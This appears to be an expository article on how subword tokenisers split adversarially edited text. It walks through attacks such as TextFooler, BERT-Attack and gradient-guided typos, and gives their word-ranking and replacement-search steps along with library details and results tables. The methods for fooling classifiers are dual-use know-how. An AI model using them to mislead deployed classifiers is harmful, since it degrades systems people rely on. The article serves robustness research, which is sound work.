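# How subword tokenisation changes adversarial text between the attacker and the model

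## From a sentence to the tokens a model reads

An adversarial text example is text that someone has altered so that a language model gets it wrong while a human reader still gets it right. Researchers build such examples to measure robustness, meaning how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when the wording changes but the meaning does not. For most of the models they test, a program called a tokeniser first cuts the altered text into tokens, and the model receives only the resulting list. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, which can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Subword tokenisers keep common words whole and build rarer ones out of parts. When an attacker edits letters or words, the tokeniser cuts the edited string afresh and may produce tokens the attacker did not expect.

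### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example from a film review. Its attack program, TextFooler, took the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" and replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The classifier's output changed from negative to positive, though no reader would take the new sentence for praise. The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with one stored vector per whole word, so subword pieces played no part in this failure. In a subword model, each replacement word could be one token or several.

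Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, put the definition in terms of people: an altered input counts as an attack if the model misclassifies it and a typical human would not. No program can check the human half of that, so working definitions put measurements in its place. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, use a typical set. Given a classifier $f$ and a text $X$ with true label $y$, the attacker needs an altered text $X'$ such that

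- $f(X') \neq y$, so the label is wrong;
- the share of words that differ between $X$ and $X'$ stays under a threshold;
- an automatic similarity score between the two texts stays above another threshold;
- the attacker has sent the model no more than a fixed number of queries.

The second condition counts words. The model works on tokens, and a one-word edit can change several of them.

Whether such measurements match human judgement has to be tested. Jin and colleagues mixed 100 altered film-review sentences with the originals and had human judges label them all. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining 8 per cent may reflect ordinary disagreement between judges, but some of those sentences probably did change in meaning, and an automatic count would still include them as successful attacks.

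Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft-label access, where the model returns its confidence scores, from hard-label access, where it returns only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds examples against substitute models, without querying the target, and hopes they also fool the target. Liu and colleagues regard white-box access as unrealistic for most attacks on deployed systems but useful to people testing their own models.

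Two numbers summarise the result, and people mix them up. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has run, so lower means a stronger attack. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, a widely used subword model, on film reviews. Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, and the attack changed about one word in six. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. Chen and colleagues attempt only inputs that the model got right to begin with, since there is nothing to attack in the others. Under that convention the two measures convert into each other:

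$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For BERT on film reviews this gives (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6 per cent. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 88.5 per cent, because it would credit the attack with the 14 per cent of reviews that BERT had already misclassified. A paper's wording does not always make the convention clear. Jin and colleagues describe their denominator as the total number of adversarial examples, but their published success rates match the formula above. On one task, for example, accuracy drops from 84.3 to 3.5 per cent and they report a success rate of 95.8 per cent.

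### From string to vectors

Some tokenisers first lower-case the string, strip accents or collapse runs of spaces. Tokenisers then split the string into chunks called pretokens, usually at spaces and punctuation, and process each pretoken separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that because tokens do not cross the spaces between words, the same space-delimited word always produces the same tokens. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so Zheng and colleagues write their example as "_cat", with the underscore standing for the space.

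The coarse split follows a hand-written pattern, which can treat similar text inconsistently. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2's pattern splits "OpenAI's system" into "OpenAI", "'s" and "system", keeping the possessive ending in one piece. But it splits "Inc.'s" into "Inc", ".'" and "s", which Vieira and colleagues think nobody intended. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) points out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words. The coarse split therefore divides text in these languages much less, and the next stage can join characters across what a reader would call separate words.

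The tokeniser then cuts each pretoken into tokens from its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Leaving aside details of whitespace, Berglund and van der Merwe say that each word of "taking a ride on a boat" is a single token in this vocabulary, while "vessel" is split into "ves" and "sel".

Each token has a number. In GPT-2, "the" is 1169, "t" is 83 and "he" is 258. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings, and everything it computes afterwards starts from those rows, which don't include the spelling. Row 1169 has no built-in connection to rows 83 and 258, even though "t" and "he" together spell "the", so any similarity between them comes from training.

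White-box attackers, who have access to the model's gradients, therefore typically work on token IDs or embeddings, after the text has been tokenised. Black-box attackers lack gradients and write a string, which the tokeniser then splits.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, is the most common subword scheme in current language models. Training starts from single bytes or characters. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text, joins them into a new token, adds the token to the vocabulary, and repeats the process. Sawada and Goyal (2025) stress in *Train It and Forget It* that training also produces an ordered list of the merges. This list holds more information than the vocabulary because it records which two parts formed each token and the order of the merges.

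To encode a new string, the tokeniser splits each pretoken into single characters. It then finds the highest-ranked merge on that list whose two parts are adjacent, joins the leftmost such pair, and searches again from the top of the list. It stops when no merge applies.

A toy list of four merges is enough to show everything that matters here:

1. u + i
2. j + ui
3. jui + c
4. c + y

The vocabulary is the single letters plus the four tokens these merges create: ui, jui, juic and cy. "Juicy" goes through the following steps.

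| Pieces so far | Merges that could apply | Merge applied |
|---|---|---|
| j, u, i, c, y | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| j, ui, c, y | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| jui, c, y | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| juic, y | none | stop |

The result is [juic, y]. Merge 4 could have applied at each of the first three steps, but a higher-ranked merge went first each time. Merges 1 and 2 left the c alone, but merge 3 made it part of a longer token, so there was no separate c for merge 4 to join to the y.

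Merge 4 can still fire in other words, such as "icy", where no higher-priority merge applies and the result is [i, cy]. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that a merge fires on some string if and only if it fires on the string made by joining its own two parts. Merge 4 passes this test because "cy" encodes to the single token cy. They also construct a list with a merge that fails. Its merges are a + b, a + bc, b + c and ab + c, in that order. The second can never fire, because in "abc" the first merge always joins a to b before bc can form. Lists that come from real training do not contain such merges. So when a merge fails to fire in a particular word, as merge 4 does in "juicy", the neighbouring letters are the cause.

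Implementations replay the merge list in slightly different ways. One goes back to the top of the list after every join, and another applies each merge everywhere it can before moving to the next. Berglund and van der Merwe show that both produce the same tokens if every multi-character part of a merge is the product of an earlier merge. Any list produced by training meets this condition.

### Decoding and encoding again

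Decoding is much simpler, because the tokeniser just joins the tokens back into a string. [juic, y] decodes to "juicy", and so does [jui, cy], since both of its tokens are in the vocabulary and together they spell the word. But if the tokeniser then encodes "juicy", it runs through the table above and returns [juic, y], even when the string came from [jui, cy].

The *canonical segmentation* of a string is the token sequence that the model's own tokeniser returns for it, which for "juicy" is [juic, y]. A *round trip* decodes a token sequence to a string and encodes that string again. A *reachable sequence* is a token sequence that some input string produces. The sequence [jui, cy] is not reachable, because only "juicy" could produce it, and the tokeniser encodes "juicy" as [juic, y].

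The toy vocabulary allows seven sequences that spell "juicy":

- [juic, y]
- [jui, cy]
- [jui, c, y]
- [j, ui, cy]
- [j, ui, c, y]
- [j, u, i, cy]
- [j, u, i, c, y]

Only the first is reachable. Real vocabularies allow far more segmentations. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) count 78 encodings of "Hello, world" in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, and the 2025 paper on canonical encodings reports hundreds. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, but only one segmentation is canonical.

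The general rule has two halves. Decoding an encoded string returns the string:

$$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(s)) = s$$

Encoding a decoded token sequence $t$ need not return the sequence:

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(t)) = t \quad \text{only if } t \text{ is reachable}$$

The first half makes the round trip a valid test of reachability. If $t$ is reachable, then $t = \text{encode}(s)$ for some string $s$. Decoding $t$ gives $s$, and encoding $s$ gives $t$ again, so the round trip leaves $t$ unchanged. Conversely, if the round trip leaves $t$ unchanged, then $t$ is the encoding of the string it decodes to, so it is reachable by definition.

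Vieira, Liu and colleagues list real cases from GPT-2 in their 2025 paper. The pair [th, e] comes back from a round trip as the single token [the], while [Th, ing] comes back as [T, hing]. The tokeniser splits the "Th", which an English speaker would keep together, because it applies merges by rank, without reference to English spelling. A round trip can also lengthen a sequence, as when the two tokens [Th, inging] come back as three, [T, hing, ing].

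The model has no check for unreachable sequences. Its embedding table has a row for jui and a row for cy, so it will accept the pair and produce a prediction. However, if its training text went through the same fixed tokeniser, that pair never appeared in training. An attack program that picks token numbers directly can easily produce an unreachable sequence, and Guo and colleagues reported this split of "juicy" in their program's output.

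The first half of the rule has exceptions. In *The Foundations of Tokenization*, Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) call a tokeniser exact if decoding always undoes encoding, and they list the tidying stage among the implementation choices that often break this. A tokeniser that lower-cases its input gives "Juicy" and "juicy" the same tokens, so decoding cannot restore the capital. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked does this, so an edit that only changes capitals does not change that model's input. Such tidying usually doesn't affect the round-trip test for token sequences, because lower-casing a string that is already in lower case changes nothing. Unknown characters are a bigger problem, because some tokenisers replace any symbol outside their alphabet with one catch-all token. Many different strings then share an encoding, and the original symbol cannot be recovered.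 Tokenisers that start from bytes avoid this, because any character can be written as bytes.

### WordPiece and Unigram

BPE's two main rivals choose pieces by other rules. WordPiece, which BERT uses, encodes a word without ranked merges, repeatedly taking the longest token in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of what remains. On the toy vocabulary this also gives [juic, y], but the two methods can disagree. Sawada and Goyal show that "quantize" becomes [qu, an, tize] under BPE merges and [quanti, z, e] under the longest-prefix rule, while a search for the fewest tokens finds [quant, ize]. Unigram tokenisers assign each token a probability and ordinarily return the segmentation with the highest combined probability, though in training they can also draw segmentations at random. Suppose, with invented log-probabilities, that juic scores −9, y −4, jui −7 and cy −5. Then [jui, cy] totals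 −12 and beats [juic, y] at −13, and if the other five segmentations score lower still, the Unigram tokeniser returns [jui, cy]. That makes [jui, cy] the reachable sequence, and a round trip through text would replace [juic, y] with it. Liu and colleagues count such differences between tokenisers among the reasons why gradient-based transfer attacks, which are routine for images, are hard to carry over to text.

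## Tracing one edited word through the tokeniser

Deleting the "i" from "juicy" stops the toy tokeniser from using its first three merges. Merge 1 applies only to a u followed by an i, which "jucy" lacks, and merges 2 and 3 build on the result of merge 1. This leaves the c available for merge 4, which joins it to the y, so the output is [j, u, cy] rather than [juic, y]. The model receives three tokens instead of two, none of them in the original list, although a person sees only one missing letter.

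The tokeniser is working normally here. It returned the canonical segmentation of a new string, so [j, u, cy] is reachable. The split [jui, cy], which Guo and colleagues found in their attack's output, is a different problem. The text sent to the model is still "juicy", but the tokeniser gives the model a different token sequence from the one the attack program tested. The word "re-segmentation" covers both cases, and they are easy to confuse.

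### A changed string or an unreachable sequence

| | The edit changes the string | The attack holds an unreachable sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before | [juic, y] | [jui, cy] |
| Text sent to the model | "jucy" | "juicy" |
| Tokens the model receives | [j, u, cy] | [juic, y] |
| What can go wrong | The model misreads a word that a person still recognises | The attack's measured effect may not carry over to the real input |

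Three token lists are enough to tell the cases apart. Let $s$ be the original string, $s'$ the edited one, and $T$ the token sequence that the attack program used to represent $s'$ while it searched:

$$A = \text{encode}(s), \qquad B = \text{encode}(s'), \qquad T$$

Comparing $A$ with $B$ shows how the edit changed the tokens. Comparing $T$ with $B$ shows whether the model will receive what the attacker tested. An attack that only edits strings and queries the model with them has no separate $T$, so only the first comparison applies.

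*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that imitates typing errors by swapping one subword for another. In one example, the program holds the tokens bo, sl and on, which spell "boslon". The tokeniser encodes this misspelling as bos and lon, so the model receives different tokens from the ones the program optimised.

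Comparing only token IDs can suggest an edit where the text has not changed. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes "phantom edits", in which a language model asked to replace a word produces different token IDs that decode to exactly the same text.

### How much of the word survives

If a tokeniser is exact, two different strings can never share a token sequence, so every edit changes the tokens somewhere. How much it changes them depends on where the edit falls. Deleting each letter of "juicy" in turn gives five strings, all one deletion away from the original:

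| Letter deleted | String | Tokens | Original tokens that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | uicy | [ui, cy] | none |
| u | jicy | [j, i, cy] | none |
| i | jucy | [j, u, cy] | none |
| c | juiy | [jui, y] | y |
| y | juic | [juic] | juic |

The token count ranges from one to three, but it is a poor guide to how much an edit changes the original tokens. "Uicy" has as many tokens as "juicy" but shares none of them. Adding a letter at the end changes less, because "juicyy" becomes [juic, y, y], which keeps both original tokens.

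Published examples range from edits that keep all of a word's original tokens to edits that keep none. BERT's tokeniser splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness". In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) add a third s to the end and get "robust", "ness" and "s". In an example from Liu, Yu and colleagues, "boston" is a single token, but "bosfon" becomes "bo", "sf" and "on".

Printed splits like these cannot replace running the tokeniser. A tokeniser that always takes the longest matching prefix cannot produce both "boston" examples. The split of "boslon" requires "bos" to be in the vocabulary, so the split of "bosfon" would also have to begin with "bos". Liu, Yu and colleagues attack four models whose tokenisers differ, so the two examples may come from different tokenisers.

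### Edits that change the cut

Misspelling is the most obvious reason a word fragments. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". But not every typo fragments a word. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out in *TokSuite* (2025) that a tokeniser trained on web text with many instances of "teh" may well have a single token for it. Printing the token lists before and after the edit shows how many of the original tokens survive and how many new ones appear.

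A rarer synonym can also split into more tokens, with no spelling mistake. On the toy merges, replacing "juicy" with "succulent" turns two tokens into nine, because none of the four merges applies to the new word. Some defences look for unusually rare words, which are also likely to be split. Recording the token count of both words lets you later compare synonyms that split with synonyms that stay whole.

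Tracing a changed inflection starts with checking whether the tokeniser splits the word at all. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) shows how a tokeniser could split "danced" into "dance" and "d" but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", giving one verb two different stems. However, the paper also found that BERT's tokeniser and a BPE tokeniser with 30,000 entries both keep each of these words as a single token. An attack that only changed inflections still cut BERT's accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 83.4 to 58.7 per cent. When both forms are single tokens, the edit replaces one embedding with another, so splitting cannot explain the error.

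Capitals matter only if the tokeniser keeps them. On the toy merges, "Juicy" becomes [J, ui, cy], because merge 2 applies only to a lowercase j. The first check is therefore whether the model is cased. If it is, the first word of each sentence also needs checking, because an attack that replaces or moves that word can add or remove a capital.

A space affects how the tokeniser splits the words on both sides of it. If an attacker adds one inside "juicy", the tokeniser handles "jui" and "cy" as separate pretokens and returns the pieces jui and cy. In most tokenisers these still differ from the attacker's [jui, cy], because the tokeniser marks whether a piece begins a word or continues one. Many also store "hello" with a leading space and "hello" without it as two different tokens, as Altıntaş and colleagues note. They give the Turkish example "gün sayısı" (day count). After a spacing error,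 the tokeniser of mBERT, the multilingual BERT, returns "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while the Llama-3.2 tokeniser returns "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Both split "sayısı", and Llama-3.2 also splits "gün".

Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, measured what space edits add to an attack. They ran an attack that could misspell up to ten words per text, with four attempts at each word, both with and without the option to split and join words.

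| Model and task | No attack | Letter edits only | Letter and space edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (IMDb) | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| BERT, short review sentences (SST) | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews (IMDb) | 90.8 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, short review sentences (SST) | 93.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

The numbers are percentage accuracy on 500 texts. Both runs had the same budget, so space edits replaced some letter edits, and accuracy hardly changed. That suggests the two kinds of edit do roughly equal harm. Tracing a lost or added space involves inspecting the tokens of both neighbouring words and the markers that show where a word begins.

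The last cause on the list is a side effect of software, because many attack programs tokenise a text, discard the original and edit the tokenised version. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a widely used attack library, reports that this causes errors in capitalisation and word segmentation, so the library stores the original text alongside its edits. A news example printed by Liu, Yu and colleagues is all in lower case and contains "( cnn / money )", with a space inside each bracket. An uncased BERT splits at punctuation, so it gives the same tokens for this text as for a version with normal capitals and spacing. A tokeniser that keeps capitals and attaches spaces to the following token would give different tokens throughout the sentence, even though the attack changed only one word.

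Researchers can catch this by running each unedited text through the attack software with edits turned off and comparing the output with the input, character by character. If the two differ, they can also measure the model's accuracy on the output. The software caused any accuracy lost at that stage.

### What the model receives

After the edit from "juicy" to "jucy", the model looks up three embeddings it would not otherwise have used. The embedding table does not link them to "juic". *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared whole words with their parts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Assignment" against "assign" and "ment" scored 0.21, and "import" against "im" and "port" scored 0.13. So even a correctly spelled word, once split, starts out far from the whole word's embedding. These scores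 compare only input vectors, and later layers can still recover the word from its parts and context.

The extra token also shifts every token after it. If "juicy" opens the sentence, the next token moves from third place to fourth, and in a model like BERT, which adds a position vector to each embedding, every later input changes slightly. This is probably the mildest of the changes, since common words appear in many positions in the training data. The added length matters more when the text is near the model's limit. Jezabek and Singh restricted their classifiers to 128 tokens, and under such a limit each extra token early in a long review can push one off the end. An attacker could therefore remove the last words of a review from the model's input without editing them.

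In most texts, the token count grows only slightly. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that one-letter typos in 110 prompts raised GPT-2's token count by 8% on average. Heavier edits raise it further, and Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found that across different character edits, the loss of correct answers rose with the growth in token count. But changing more letters both adds tokens and makes more words unrecognisable, so the correlation does not show which of these causes the loss.

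Subword models also give an attacker more distinct inputs to try. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) points out that a classifier with one vector per whole word treats every word outside its vocabulary alike. A word-piece classifier treats each combination of characters as a different input. Ten misspellings of "juicy" might all be the same unknown word to a whole-word model but can be ten different token sequences to a subword model. The attacker keeps whichever one works, and it still counts as one changed word in the attack's budget.

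The damage a typo does can depend on how the model embeds the tokens, as well as on how the tokeniser splits the word. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares two language models that use the same GPT-2 tokeniser, so a typo produces the same tokens in both. One has ordinary embeddings and the other builds each token's vector from its bytes. For one pair of prompts, the paper measures a typo-induced shift in the predicted next-token probabilities of 1.59 in the ordinary model and 0.29 in the byte-based one. The comparison rests on a single training run.

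Altıntaş and colleagues instead trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokeniser, and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions with realistic errors. On noisy English text, which includes typos and spacing errors, the models with GPT-2's and ByT5's tokenisers each lost 14 per cent of their accuracy, even though ByT5's tokeniser reads single bytes and so has no subwords to split differently. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte model lost 4 per cent and the GPT-2 one lost 7 per cent. The English set starts from only 40 questions, so small gaps mean little, but removing subwords clearly did not remove the problem.

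### The Adv-BERT typo experiment

In 2020, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of a single typo on an uncased BERT that labelled sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Their program computed a gradient for each token and found the word containing the token with the largest gradient. It then tried typos in that word that a person might make at a keyboard. If one changed the prediction, the program stopped. Otherwise, it kept the typo that scored best and began another round. For comparison, they also put typos into random words and into the words with the smallest gradients. Without typos, BERT labelled 92.9 per cent of the sentences correctly.

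| Word that receives the typo | Accuracy after 1 typo | Accuracy after 10 typos |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| Random | 86.1 | 39.3 |
| Smallest gradient | 91.7 | 83.9 |

The 69.0 is slightly uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 70.3 for what appears to be the same setting, and the 22.6-point drop quoted in the text matches 70.3. In the random setting, accuracy after ten typos is well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, which suggests that the program chose only the word at random and still picked harmful typos. With the largest-gradient rule, accuracy stops falling after about seven typos because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelt.

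Typos reduced performance more on question answering. One typo in the question's most sensitive word cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4 to 23.6 per cent, and even a typo in the least sensitive word cut it to 41.8 per cent.

Sun and colleagues suggest that BERT is sensitive to typos because typos change how its tokeniser splits words. In their example, "inspire" became "inspird", which was split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Of the typo types they tried, inserting a letter did the least harm, which they attribute to the tokens changing little in cases such as "applee". Both observations fit the explanation, but the experiment cannot establish it, because the typo also removes the word "inspire" from the sentence. A sentiment classifier that loses its most informative word should do worse however the tokeniser splits the misspelling.

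Their own comparison shows this happening. They tested the typos chosen against BERT on a classifier that uses GloVe, a set of whole-word vectors, and has no subwords. One typo lowered its accuracy from 85.4 to 79.0 per cent. The program selected each typo because it hurt BERT, so BERT's accuracy would fall further even if both models were equally fragile. The gap between this 6.4-point loss and BERT's 22.6-point loss therefore can't all be attributed to segmentation. The effect also depends heavily on which word is edited. One typo lowers BERT's accuracy by about 1 point in the least sensitive word and about 24 points in the most sensitive. The least sensitive words are often ones like "the" and "it", which give little indication of whether a review is favourable.

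Deleting the misspelt word would help to separate the effect of losing the word from the effect of its fragments. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) uses this baseline in a search task, and notes that BERT's tokeniser lets a model recover from some typos when the pieces stay intact. In the sentiment task, if "inspird" did no more harm than deleting the word, the loss of the word would be enough to explain the error. If it did more harm, the fragments themselves would be misleading the model. In a related test, *Noisy Text Data* fed BERT whole words without splitting them, and accuracy on misspelt text got worse. That suggests the fragments are of some use, although the change also affected correctly spelt words missing from BERT's vocabulary.

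The other control keeps "inspire" correctly spelt but forces it into smaller tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call this retokenisation in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, where they compare it with typos in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They gave the model programming prompts and measured how far each kind of change moved its internal state at the last token. As training went on, the average shift shrank for both kinds in every layer except the last, where it grew. The model had therefore learned to ignore much of the effect of a changed segmentation, even though it had seen only canonical segmentations in training. Typed text usually can't produce a forced segmentation like this, so a tester has to pass the tokens to the model directly, and the result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by typing.

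## Attacks that replace whole words in a subword model

A black-box attack that swaps "contrived" for "engineered" sends the model the whole edited sentence as text, so every score it gets back comes from the canonical segmentation. An unreachable token sequence such as [jui, cy] cannot affect the result. Common attack libraries work this way. TextAttack passes the model a list of text inputs, and OpenAttack turns each candidate back into a string before querying the model.

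The tokeniser still splits the new word differently from the old one, and this affects the search. If a program tries "succulent" in place of "juicy", the resulting score reflects the combined effect of the new meaning, the word's rarity and its nine toy tokens. The program keeps whichever candidate worsens the model's output most, so it can end up choosing badly split words even though none of its code deals with tokens.

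Attacks that replace whole words probably often insert words that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared the words that attacks removed from news texts with their replacements. For TextFooler, the median removed word occurred 736 times in the classifier's training data, and the median replacement 18 times. Subword tokenisers tend to split rare words, although Hauser and colleagues did not count tokens.

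Saving the examples and testing them again can still introduce errors. OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack (described below) lower-cases each sentence before attacking it, so the fair baseline for a cased model is its accuracy on the lower-cased original texts.

The examples printed in the BERT-Attack paper also have a space before each apostrophe, as in "i 'm glad" and "tilney 's death", and GPT-2's tokeniser would split these differently from the normal spelling. To avoid this problem, researchers can save the exact string the attack submitted, send it to the model again and confirm that the wrong label comes back.

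### How BERT-Attack chooses a word

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another. The victim is fine-tuned for a task such as sentiment classification. The attacker's copy is the original masked language model, which predicts the word that belongs at each position in a sentence.

The attack starts by ranking the words. It replaces each word $w$ in the sentence $S$ with a mask marker and records how far the victim's score $o_y$ for the correct label $y$ falls:

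$$I_w = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w})$$

A large $I_w$ means that the victim relies heavily on that word. Ranking words by $I_w$ makes the attack much more effective. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy under attack was 7.9 per cent when the program started with the most important words, 20.2 per cent when it took words in random order and 27.2 per cent when it started with the least important.

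Even the word ranking depends on the tokeniser. OpenAttack hides a word by replacing it with BERT's unknown-word marker. A BERT tokeniser recognises the marker as one special token, but RoBERTa's marker is spelt differently, so its tokeniser would split BERT's marker into ordinary pieces. The ranking would then measure the effect of inserting stray punctuation and letters. The final scores would still be correct, but the attack might start with the wrong words.

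Next, the masked language model proposes replacements. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the chosen word visible, although *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes BERT-Attack as masking it. If the program hid "cat" in "I like the cat", Li and colleagues argue, the model could just as well suggest "dog". With every word visible, a single run of the model also gives predictions for all positions. The program takes the K most likely tokens at the chosen position and removes very common function words. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms, because BERT's predictions do not separate them from synonyms.

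Finally, the program puts each candidate into the sentence and queries the victim. It stops if the label changes. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowered the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word on the list. TextAttack's recipe, based on correspondence with the paper's author, sets K to 48 and limits changes to 40 per cent of the words.

TextFooler runs a similar loop but gets its candidates elsewhere. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of a word in a set of word vectors that researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The rest of the sentence plays no part in that lookup. Li and colleagues ran both attacks against fine-tuned BERT models, on 1,000 texts per task:

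| Task | Accuracy before attack | After BERT-Attack | After TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-Attack / TextFooler | Queries per text, BERT-Attack / TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG News topics | 94.2 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 89.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 |

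BERT-Attack is slightly stronger than TextFooler on the longer texts and takes much less computation. TextFooler is stronger on SNLI, where the edited sentences average eight words and give BERT little context.

The two attacks also change the token list differently. BERT-Attack replaces a single-token word with another entry in BERT's vocabulary, so if the victim has the same vocabulary, one token replaces one token and the other tokens keep their positions. TextFooler's word list doesn't come from BERT's vocabulary, so its replacements can have any number of tokens. The frequency counts are consistent with this, since BERT-Attack's median replacement on news occurred 344 times in the training data, against TextFooler's 18. Hauser and colleagues offer another explanation, that BERT-Attack's looser similarity rules give it more words to choose from.

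### Words with several pieces

When the chosen word has several pieces, BERT-Attack's masked language model predicts a token for each piece separately, so the program has to assemble a word from the parts. With $t$ pieces and $K$ candidates for each, there are $K^t$ combinations. At $K = 48$, that is 2,304 for a two-piece word, 110,592 for a three-piece word and more than five million for a four-piece word. Li and colleagues rank the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sequence is under a language model, and test only the $K$ best on the victim model.

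The libraries handle this step differently. TextAttack's recipe carries a warning that the attack is "super slow" and suggests a smaller K. Its code for masked-model word swaps computes the perplexity of every combination, but the line that sorts them doesn't store the result, so the program keeps the first 48 in the order it generated them. The last piece changes fastest in that order, so for a two-piece word, nearly all 48 begin with the model's top prediction for the first piece. Because the word was visible to the model, that prediction is usually the original piece. Candidates for "juicy" would mostly be "juic" with different endings, which makes this closer to a spelling attack than a synonym attack.

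OpenAttack takes only four predictions per piece and ranks the first 24 combinations. If the model predicts a word-starting token in the second piece's position, OpenAttack leaves a space before it, while TextAttack joins it to the first piece. Two papers reporting "BERT-Attack" results can therefore have tested different candidates for every multi-piece word, so a robustness report should name the implementation and its settings.

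In both libraries, the victim's tokeniser splits the assembled word again. If the pieces are "jui" and "cy", they spell the original word, "juicy", and both libraries discard a candidate identical to the word it replaces. The tokeniser may split other combinations into different tokens from the ones the program ranked. This makes the ranking less useful, but the measurement is still sound because the victim always scores the string itself.

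Li and colleagues tested how much the multi-piece words contribute by running the attack again and skipping them:

| Task | Words attacked | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | all | 5.1 | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| Yelp | single-token words only | 7.1 | 4.3% | 0.74 |
| MNLI | all | 11.9 | 7.9% | 0.68 |
| MNLI | single-token words only | 14.7 | 9.3% | 0.63 |

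On 1,000 texts, those gaps mean that the attack fools the model on 20 more Yelp reviews and 28 more MNLI pairs when it can use multi-piece words. Without those words, it still causes about 98 per cent of the accuracy loss on Yelp and 96 per cent on MNLI. The attack can therefore achieve nearly all of its effect by swapping one whole token for another, without changing how the text is split.

The ablation does not show how much harm splitting does in general, because it removes only certain words as targets. Those words are rarer, so the victim may rely on them more or less than on others. The running times also suggest that the paper's own program cut the list of combinations short, so a fuller search might have gained more. Including multi-piece words raised the time per IMDb review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, which is little extra time for scoring 110,592 combinations for each three-piece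 word.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

A white-box attacker can avoid most of the queries. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets out the standard method. Let $L$ be a quantity that rises as the model does worse, $e$ the embedding of the current word and $\hat{e}$ the embedding of a possible replacement. The gradient $\nabla_e L$ gives the slope of $L$ at the current word, so the attacker can estimate the effect of the swap without running the model on it:

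$$L(\text{new}) - L(\text{old}) \approx (\hat{e} - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (1, 1), and the gradient is (2, −1). A replacement at (2, 1) moves the embedding by (1, 0), so the estimate is +2. A replacement at (1, 3) moves it by (0, 2), so the estimate is −2. The attacker would choose the first. One matrix multiplication computes this estimate for every vocabulary entry at every position. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the two words. One of Michel's variants allows only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, partly to keep that assumption reasonable.

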